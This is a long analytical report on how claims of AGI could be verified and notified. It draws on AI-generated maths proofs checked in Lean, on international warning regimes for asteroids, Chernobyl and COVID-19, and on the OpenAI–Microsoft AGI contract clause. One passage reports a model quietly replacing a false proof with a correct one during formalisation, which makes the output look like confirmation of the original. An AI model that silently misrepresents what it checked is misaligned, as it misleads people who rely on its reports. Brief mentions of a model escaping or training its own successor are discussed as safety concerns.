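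Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but the true error rate is probably higher. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and mathematicians may need years to read them all. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group about the release, and that the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

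### What a Lean check leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as the code states it, but somebody still has to check that this is the intended theorem. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The written proof can also be wrong even if the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tried this with a simple claim, that

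x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the expression itself equals 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean code ran without errors might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

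Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous proof, from September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. At one point the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

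Lean also doesn't check whether a result is original. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Outside experts can check a proof only if the developer releases it. In late October OpenAI claimed to have a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It withheld the text while a committee of five physicists examined it, so outside mathematicians could not check the proof.

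### Why general ability has no such check

A mathematical proof is a finite text that contains all the evidence for its theorem, whereas a claim of AGI is about what a system would do on tasks nobody has given it yet. Testers can only try a sample of those tasks and judge how far the results extend to the rest. They also need access to the system itself, since its past answers do not show how it would handle a new problem.

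A proof in Lean would require an exact mathematical definition of general ability, and no such definition exists. Even with one, nobody knows how to prove that a large trained model meets it.

Some tasks in a test of AGI could have answers that a computer can check, such as proofs, or programs that must produce a known output. A panel should use tasks like these where it can. But much of what people do at work has no such answer. Managing a team or advising a patient requires judgement, and experts often disagree about whether someone has done it well.

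Even a perfect set of proofs would reveal little about whether a system is general. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published work on 372 of them (9%), without listing the failures. The missing list does not affect whether a published theorem is true, because failed attempts at other problems do not weaken a valid proof. Sutherland still wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems. Validators of an AGI claim would have to insist on such a list, because a pattern in the failures could show that the system was not general.

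## International duties to notify: asteroids, nuclear accidents and epidemics

The physicists at OPERA and LIGO decided for themselves when to announce their results, and the SETI declaration's provision for notifying the UN Secretary-General is not binding. Governments have made firmer arrangements for three dangers that cross borders. Asteroid observers warn the UN when a collision becomes likely enough, and international law requires states to report nuclear accidents and dangerous outbreaks of disease.

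### How the asteroid network decides to warn

In February 2013 an asteroid roughly 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. That December the UN General Assembly welcomed a plan for two groups to deal with such threats, and both started work in 2014.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and institutions that find and track asteroids. NASA coordinates the network, which had eight signatories in early 2017, including a British amateur astronomer. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), chaired by the European Space Agency, brings together 20 space agencies, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. It advises on responses in space to a threatening asteroid, such as sending a probe or pushing it off course.

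The two groups proposed three thresholds in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017):

- IAWN warns of a possible impact if the probability is above 1% and the object is more than 10 metres across.
- Countries should start preparing on the ground if the probability is above 10%, the impact would come within 20 years and the object is more than 20 metres across.
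- SMPAG should start planning space missions if the probability is above 1%, the impact would come within 50 years and the object is more than 50 metres across.

IAWN and SMPAG chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late. They thought governments and individuals could understand the figure, and that an occasional alert would show the network was working. The 20-metre limit reflects the surprising damage at Chelyabinsk.

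Observatories send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. NASA's centre in California, a European Space Agency centre and an Italian service called NEODyS then calculate the chance of impact separately, each by its own method. The thresholds for notification come with no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The network issued its first formal warning outside an exercise in January 2025. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on assignment to NASA, reconstructed what happened from 900 emails and interviews with 36 experts.

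A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Telescopes in Arizona and Australia confirmed it within hours, as did a Japanese amateur with a 26-centimetre reflector. The three centres calculated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth in 2032. By 30 December it had reached level 1 on the Torino Scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10. An asteroid reaches level 1 two or three times a year, and further observations usually return it to 0 quickly.

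On 8 January 2025, wildfires forced NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to close and most of its staff to leave. Davide Farnocchia, one of its analysts, kept calculating from his home in Idaho, and the European centres continued as normal. At about the time of the next full moon, he estimated a 70% chance that the probability of impact would rise above 1%. By 21 January, the centres' estimates of that probability ranged from 0.5% to 0.99%.

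On 27 January all three centres agreed that the probability of impact had passed 1%. NASA told other US agencies the next evening. On 29 January IAWN sent its formal notice to SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informed UN member states on 30 January. The notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. It listed the regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, and warned of blast damage up to 50 km from the impact site.

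The probability kept rising for another three weeks, and journalists repeatedly asked about the increase. Astronomers know an asteroid's future position only within a zone of uncertainty, and the chance of impact depends on how much of that zone Earth takes up, as Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency explained in CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032 go up*. Suppose, for illustration, that Earth fills one of 100 equally likely patches, so the chance is 1%. If new observations rule out 50 of the empty patches, the chance doubles to 2%. If later observations rule out the patch containing Earth, the chance drops to zero. The estimated chance of impact can therefore rise for weeks even when the asteroid is going to miss.

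IAWN's steering committee met in Vienna on 4 February and agreed to notify the UN again if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April (IAWN (2025)). SMPAG met the next day. The asteroid now satisfied all three of SMPAG's criteria for planning a space mission, but the agencies decided that it was too early to recommend anything and that they could wait until the end of April or early May without losing much time.

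The full moon then interrupted observations for about a week. On 18 February the Californian centre raised its estimate to 3.1%, while the other two had 2.8% and 2.3%. The estimate fell to 1.5% on 19 February and 0.28% on 20 February, according to NASA's *Additional Observations Continue to Reduce Chance of Asteroid Impact in 2032* (2025). On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance of impact at one in 26,000 and gave the all-clear. An impact on the Moon remained possible, with an estimated probability as high as 4.3%, until observations from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out in early 2026 (NASA, 2026).

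In the first days, radar could have settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth, but the operators of NASA's Goldstone radar learned about it too late. One newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the risk zone so that it covered extra countries, and smaller papers copied it. NASA also asked other organisations to match its public messages and not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. But the measurements were public throughout, so others could calculate the odds of an impact themselves.

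The case tested the warning much more thoroughly than the response. Notifying the UN took almost no effort, and the agencies complied promptly. Planning a space mission would have taken much more work, and when the threshold for planning one was reached, the agencies treated it as guidance. They were probably right, since the danger disappeared within three weeks, but a drafter of an AGI protocol shouldn't assume that a developer would pause its training as readily as astronomers notified the UN.

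### How Chernobyl came to light

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, and the staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish scientists found similar readings elsewhere and used the wind direction to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. The Soviet news agency TASS did not confirm an accident until that evening, in a statement of a few sentences, after Swedish diplomats had asked questions in Moscow.

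Five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which took effect on 27 October 1986.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, among others. It applies when radioactive material has been or is likely to be released, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state involved must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, the exact location. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps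 it is taking. The IAEA passes the notice on, and every state must keep a contact point available around the clock.

Much of this depends on the judgement of the state that had the accident. The treaty gives no radiation dose or quantity that counts as significant, and "forthwith" could mean one hour or ten. A state has to share only the data it has, and can ask for confidentiality. The treaty gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site or check whether the notice is true. Reporting other nuclear accidents is optional. These probably include accidents with nuclear weapons, which the treaty does not list.

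The treaty also contains no sanctions. If two states disagree about whether one of them should have reported an accident, they must first negotiate. After a year, either can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of these procedures when it joined.

If the treaty had been in force in April 1986, it would have removed any doubt that the Soviet Union owed its neighbours a warning, and Swedish officials would have known which contact point to call. But Soviet officials could still have delayed by claiming that they were assessing whether the release was significant abroad.

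In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that processes nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no state reported an accident that would explain the cloud, so Europeans knew about the release only from their own instruments.

### The four questions for an epidemic

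The International Health Regulations give more precise instructions. They are binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and their second annex contains a form for deciding which events a country must report. In WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the form has four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
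3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. It can skip them for smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, because a single case of any of these is always notifiable.

The country has 24 hours to notify WHO, but this period starts only once its officials have assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. During talks on revising the rules, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand supported a 48-hour limit for the assessment, according to a compilation of proposals by WHO (2023). The final article on notification, reproduced by the Council of the European Union, has no such limit, though under an annex, countries are expected to have the capacity to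 assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

WHO can act on reports from sources such as news articles, doctors or another government without waiting for an official notice, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must reply within 24 hours with the information it has. If it refuses WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough. A government therefore cannot keep the procedure from starting by staying silent, which is the biggest difference from the nuclear treaty.

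WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after consulting the affected country, which has no veto, and a committee of outside experts. Declaring an emergency allows WHO to recommend measures such as border screening, but governments can ignore them.

### What went wrong with COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and from reports circulating online. They asked China for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied details of 44 cases on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline had passed. On the same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease in a private chat group. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee first met and failed to agree on whether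 the outbreak was one.

Two inquiries reported on the alert system in May 2021. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It found the procedures too slow for a fast-spreading respiratory disease and thought the Regulations held WHO back more than they helped it act. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's prior approval and to send investigators at short notice.

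The second inquiry, by a committee led by the German scientist Lothar Wieler, reviewed how the Regulations had worked. It was less critical of the text and put more blame on countries' failure to carry it out. It also found that governments may hesitate to report an outbreak because they fear that others will respond with bans on travel and trade. The fourth question on the form makes this worse, because it makes the likelihood of such bans a reason to notify even though that likelihood also discourages governments from notifying.

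In June 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps countries follow the rules but cannot punish violations. They did not give WHO the right to send investigators into a country without its consent.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them or entered reservations by 19 July. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, contrasts this with the new Pandemic Agreement, which will bind only countries that ratify it. Under the Regulations, a government that does nothing is bound by amendments. The same rule would be useful in an AGI protocol, because many governments may never ratify one.

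The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline (ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which quotes Reuters). A broad set of US proposals in January 2022 had prompted the revision. Italy and Israel also announced in July 2025 that they would not accept the amendments. Countries that opt out remain bound by the older rules, including the 24-hour limit.

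### An AGI claim on the same form

In a hypothetical example, a treaty obliges governments to report AI systems using a form like WHO's. A developer tells its government that an unreleased model has matched experienced staff on 45 of 50 month-long office jobs. An official at the technology ministry must then answer the form's four questions.

**Is the impact serious?** Officials using WHO's form consider factors such as deaths, the number of cases and whether hospitals can cope. The model has not hurt anyone or done anything outside the test. The official can answer yes only by predicting what people will do with it or what it might do by itself, so a cautious official could defend either answer.

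**Is it unusual or unexpected?** The answer may well be no, even if this is the most important model ever trained. The developer forecast this result a year ago, and the previous model managed 41 of the jobs. A doctor who sees an unknown disease knows that something has changed, but the official here sees a small improvement that fits a familiar trend.

**Could it spread internationally?** Customers abroad could use the model within minutes if the developer sells access online. If the developer keeps it on a guarded server, it will spread only if somebody steals it or it escapes. The answer depends on the developer's plans and security, and the official has to rely on the developer for information about both.

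**Could other countries impose restrictions?** They probably could, by banning the service or refusing to sell the developer chips. This is the easiest question on the form to answer with a yes, and in answering it the official also sees how notifying might harm the country.

With one clear yes and three arguable answers, a ministry could keep quiet without lying. It could also leave the form unfinished, since the 24-hour period would not start until it had completed the assessment. The second question causes the most trouble because the answer depends on whether the event was unexpected.

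WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report would be easier to adapt to AI. A treaty could list a few test results that a government must report every time, such as a model designing and training its own successor without human help. Officials would not have to decide whether the result was serious or surprising. The reporting deadline could run from when the developer records the result, so a ministry could not extend it by acting slowly.

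### Why only the asteroid warning went smoothly

| | Asteroids | Nuclear accidents | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chance of impact above 1% for an object over 10 metres | A release that could affect safety in another state | Two yes answers, or one case of a listed disease |
| Clock | None, though the UN informed its members within three days in 2025 | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the assessment |
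| Validator | Three centres that calculate separately | None other than the state itself | The state at first, then WHO with outside experts |
| Recipients | SMPAG and all UN member states | The IAEA and states that may be affected | WHO, which can inform other states |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | None |

None of the three arrangements punishes silence, so penalties cannot explain why the asteroid warning worked better. A more likely reason is that outsiders could check the evidence. Anyone with a good telescope could observe 2024 YR4, and three centres published their odds, so an agency that hid the danger would have been found out within days. By contrast, the Soviet government controlled the reactor and the measurements around it, and Chinese authorities controlled the hospitals and laboratories in Wuhan.

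Fear of blame or lost trade can also discourage reporting. Nobody had caused the asteroid, and no country stood to lose trade by reporting it. The Soviet Union had built and operated the reactor, so the accident reflected badly on its engineers and leaders. A government that reports an epidemic may have made no mistake and still lose tourists and exports. Astronomers also had almost eight years before the possible impact, so being wrong for a few weeks would have done little harm. The rules called for them to report a 1% chance of impact, so they could be open about their uncertainty, and a false alarm at that level was no disgrace. An AGI protocol could likewise require developers to give notice when they think they may have built AGI, well before anyone can confirm it.

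An AI developer's position is closest to that of the Soviet government after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The developer owns the system and the test results, and would bear the blame and the cost of any restrictions. It could probably also keep a secret for longer. Radiation reached Sweden in two days, and sick people in Wuhan went to doctors who talked to each other, but outsiders can detect very little about a model that stays on its developer's computers. They might notice a new data centre's demand for electricity, but they could not tell from that how capable the model was. Employees are the most likely source of a warning, and a protocol would need something like WHO's power to act on unofficial reports to make use of what they know.

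The comparison with Chernobyl has limits. When a developer publishes its model's trained parameters, the situation is closer to an asteroid detection, because any laboratory with enough computing power can test the model. Governments also have little reason to invent a meltdown or an epidemic, whereas a developer may profit from announcing an AGI that it does not have. An AGI protocol would therefore need a procedure for rejecting false reports, which the nuclear treaty lacks because it treats every reported accident as real.

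Governments could also be less willing to report AGI than an accident or an epidemic. Unlike a meltdown, AGI may give a state a military and economic advantage that it wants to keep, and reporting it may alert rivals. The state might therefore help the developer to conceal the system, and a protocol that relied on national governments to report it would then fail at the first step.

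## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From July 2019 to April 2026, a commercial contract between OpenAI and Microsoft attached legal consequences to a finding of AGI. Microsoft would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology, and under the later terms the companies would also have stopped sharing revenue. In the last six months of that period, independent experts would have had to confirm the finding first.

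### The board decides

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and soon needed far more money for computing power than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for access to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". According to a company document quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft would keep the older models, but these would lose much of their value once OpenAI had something better to sell.

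The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the contract defined AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the definition does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. It adds that nobody may be able to measure a system's performance at real jobs until companies deploy it, and that the economic value of many jobs is hard to determine.

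The clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed remote, according to Reuters. It became harder to accept as the models improved and more money was at stake. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and one of its executives testified that it had earned nearly $9.5 billion in revenue linked to OpenAI by March 2025, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. All of this depended on a decision by OpenAI's board. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025).

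### The $100 billion measure

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies included a financial test for AGI. As Willison quotes it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, and the total came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as added to the older definition, so a system would presumably have had to meet both.

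The test suited Microsoft, which would lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it everything it was owed. OpenAI was still losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The $100 billion figure could still have been disputed, though it looks much more exact than "most economically valuable work". The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first. Its board could have forecast that a new model would earn $100 billion over ten years, while Microsoft could have forecast $60 billion.

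Even actual profits would be weak evidence of whether a system was general. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that only writes software, and earn nothing directly from a far more general system used only in its own laboratory. The measure would also be useless as a safety trigger if the company had to earn the profits first, because the system would probably have been on sale for years by then.

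### The agreement of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company, and Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The two companies signed a new agreement on the same day. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced. Microsoft (2025) published the same terms. The main ones ended at different times:

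| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | After 2032, even if AGI came first |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| The revenue share | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers | At "AGI", with no step specified |
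| Size limits on AGI models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | When AGI was "declared" |

Microsoft would therefore have lost much less upon verification than under the original clause. It would have kept the right to sell OpenAI's models, including any AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It would have lost its rights to the confidential methods for developing models and to systems that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. The agreement did not count a model's architecture, trained parameters or operating code as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those.

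The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, compute thresholds would limit the amount of computation used to train its models. The companies did not publish the thresholds, and said only that they were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. The companies probably set these limits to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to overtake it.

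The last column of the table would have caused trouble in practice. The published terms suggest that if OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had taken six months to reject the claim, Microsoft would have been free of the compute thresholds in the meantime, though the full contract may say otherwise. The published terms are even less clear about exclusivity.

### Who gained from an early declaration

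In this example, which uses invented dates and sales figures, both companies expect AGI at the start of 2029, but OpenAI declares it at the start of 2028 and the panel agrees at once. During 2028, OpenAI takes in $50 billion, and Microsoft sells $10 billion of OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and Microsoft was paying OpenAI 20% of its Azure sales of OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. In a normal year, OpenAI would pay about $10 billion and get $2 billion back.

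**Under the October 2025 terms**, assuming payments in both directions stop, the early declaration leaves OpenAI $8 billion better off and Microsoft $8 billion worse off. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so its indirect share of OpenAI's gain is about $2.2 billion, which reduces its loss to about $5.8 billion. Microsoft also loses a year of access to OpenAI's research, but it can sell the new system.

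Under the original terms, Microsoft could not sell the new system and had no claim on what OpenAI earned from AGI. OpenAI's board could trigger these restrictions by itself. If half of Microsoft's Azure customers left to buy the system from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose $5 billion in sales that year.

Under the April 2026 terms, the year in which AGI is declared makes no difference to either company. OpenAI pays its 20% until 2030 or until its payments reach a cap, and Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032.

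Before April 2026, the contract therefore gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration delayed. OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Fortune suggested in 2024 that OpenAI might be avoiding the term AGI so as not to "freak people out".

The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer benefit from declaring AGI unless the experts agreed. The two companies would probably have argued instead over which experts to choose, with OpenAI preferring lenient ones and Microsoft strict ones. The panel also did not protect against OpenAI concealing AGI, because under the published terms it acted only after OpenAI declared it. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, neither Microsoft nor a worried employee would have had any stated right to convene the panel.

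It was unclear what would count as a declaration. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters. Neither company is known to have treated his remark as a declaration under the contract.

### What the companies never published

OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear to have named the members of the panel or said how they would choose them. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a press article about the agreement, described a panel as sensible but raised the question of who would choose the experts. The companies' announcement also gave no definition of AGI, standard of proof, deadline or appeal procedure. There is no public sign that anyone was appointed to the panel or that it ever met.

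On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own arrangements had not changed. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", according to OpenAI (2026). The statement did not include the definition, which could have been the 2019 wording, the profit test, both or something new. The public learned the 2019 wording only from the Musk trial, after the clause had gone.

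This secrecy mattered more than it might in an ordinary contract, where it is enough for the two parties to know the terms. A finding by the panel would have been news around the world, and nobody outside the companies could have said what it meant. If the panel had confirmed AGI under the profit test, most people would have mistaken a finding about OpenAI's earning power for one about machine intelligence.

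### The removal of April 2026

The clause came under commercial pressure as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, because a finding of AGI would have greatly changed its finances. According to Reuters, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that would stop when AGI arrived, since AGI was a "near-term thing". The immediate cause of the renegotiation seems to have been OpenAI's wish to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the Azure contract. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then negotiated new terms personally.

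The companies announced the result on 27 April 2026. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Both OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) describe these payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

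OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Commentators inferred the end of the clause from the phrase about technology progress, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called "an apparent reference" to it. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, concluded that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no formal obligation to announce AGI. The commentators are very likely right about the money and the licence, and Brockman later said that no contract depends on the term. But the announcement also does not mention Microsoft's access to research or the compute thresholds, so the public cannot tell from it what happened to either.

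Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, but a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off its income or its access to the models. By June it was also building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

### Could a panel with a clear mandate have worked?

Reuters argues that other industries have learned to avoid vague triggers when large sums are at stake. Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of events such as hurricanes to investors. The early bonds were opaque, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, it may promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves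 an experimental treatment by a certain date.

The second example, FDA approval, supports the idea of a panel more than Reuters suggests. A weather station measures wind with an instrument, whereas the FDA's experts weigh evidence about a drug and sometimes disagree. Approval works as a trigger because the buyer and the seller both accept the agency's decision, whatever they think of it. A contract can therefore rely on a matter of judgement if it names a credible body to decide and treats the decision as final.

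OpenAI and Microsoft could each have picked one expert, and those two could have picked a third, a common way to form an arbitration panel. The contract could have given the experts full access to the model and 90 days to decide, with no appeal except for fraud. Such a panel would almost certainly have produced an answer and might have kept the companies out of court.

It is less clear that the panel would have answered well. The FDA has judged whether thousands of drugs are safe and effective for a stated use, and it does so under published rules. The AGI panel would have been deciding its first case, and perhaps its only one, with billions of dollars at stake. Suppose it used the 2019 definition and found that a model outperformed people in jobs that account for 55% of all wages but only 40% of all workers. "Most economically valuable work" could be measured by wages or by workers, though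 wages fit the phrase better. Three honest experts could have decided either way, and the losing company would have blamed the choice of experts.

A clear mandate would have had to specify in advance the jobs, the method of counting and the amount of human help allowed. Specifying these is most of the work of defining AGI, and appointing a panel does not remove the need for it. If OpenAI and Microsoft did this work, they have not made it public.

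### No duty to the public

The clause originally had something like a public purpose, since it kept AGI under the control of a non-profit board instead of a large company. But the terms published in October 2025 dealt almost entirely with commercial rights. They did not require OpenAI to inform a government, publish the panel's reasons, secure the model or stop training a larger one. They mentioned safety in connection with AGI only in the "safety guardrails" attached to Microsoft's licence, which the companies did not describe.

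Two other commitments, neither of which depended on the panel, addressed some of the same issues. According to Fortune, California's attorney general said he had secured concessions under which OpenAI would prioritise safety. OpenAI also promises in its charter to assist a rival that is close to AGI.

Verification would have rewarded OpenAI when a safety protocol would restrain it. In the example above, the company would have had an extra $8 billion to spend in the year after experts confirmed that it had built AGI, and nothing in the published terms would have stopped it from spending the money on a more powerful system. If confirmation had led to inspections and a pause in training, OpenAI might never have declared AGI, and the panel could not have met without that declaration.

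The public also had no say in whether the clause survived. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote it, and they could drop it when it interfered with a deal with Amazon. A protocol meant to protect anyone else would need to be based on a law or treaty that the developer and its investors cannot cancel on their own.

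## The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

After April 2026, a claim of AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. On 3 September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president came close to claiming that AGI had arrived, and three days later the head of Nvidia claimed it without qualification. No expert panel examined either statement, but researchers had already proposed several tests of general intelligence, and some of Astra's published results are relevant to them.

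### What Brockman and Huang said

Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Greg Brockman was more receptive to the claim when he briefed reporters on 3 September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people looking back might date the arrival of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026),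 he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

OpenAI's official account on X announced Astra with benchmark results and did not use the term AGI (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Two days later Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra, called the town of Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied to him on 6 September with "AGI has arrived". Huang congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

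Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived with Astra in September.

Brockman shared Huang's post but kept his own wording vague. According to Business Today, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning and that people could credit it to Astra, its predecessor or its successor. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory could control and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling them at full speed for much longer.

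Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry's claims, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and smarter at what.

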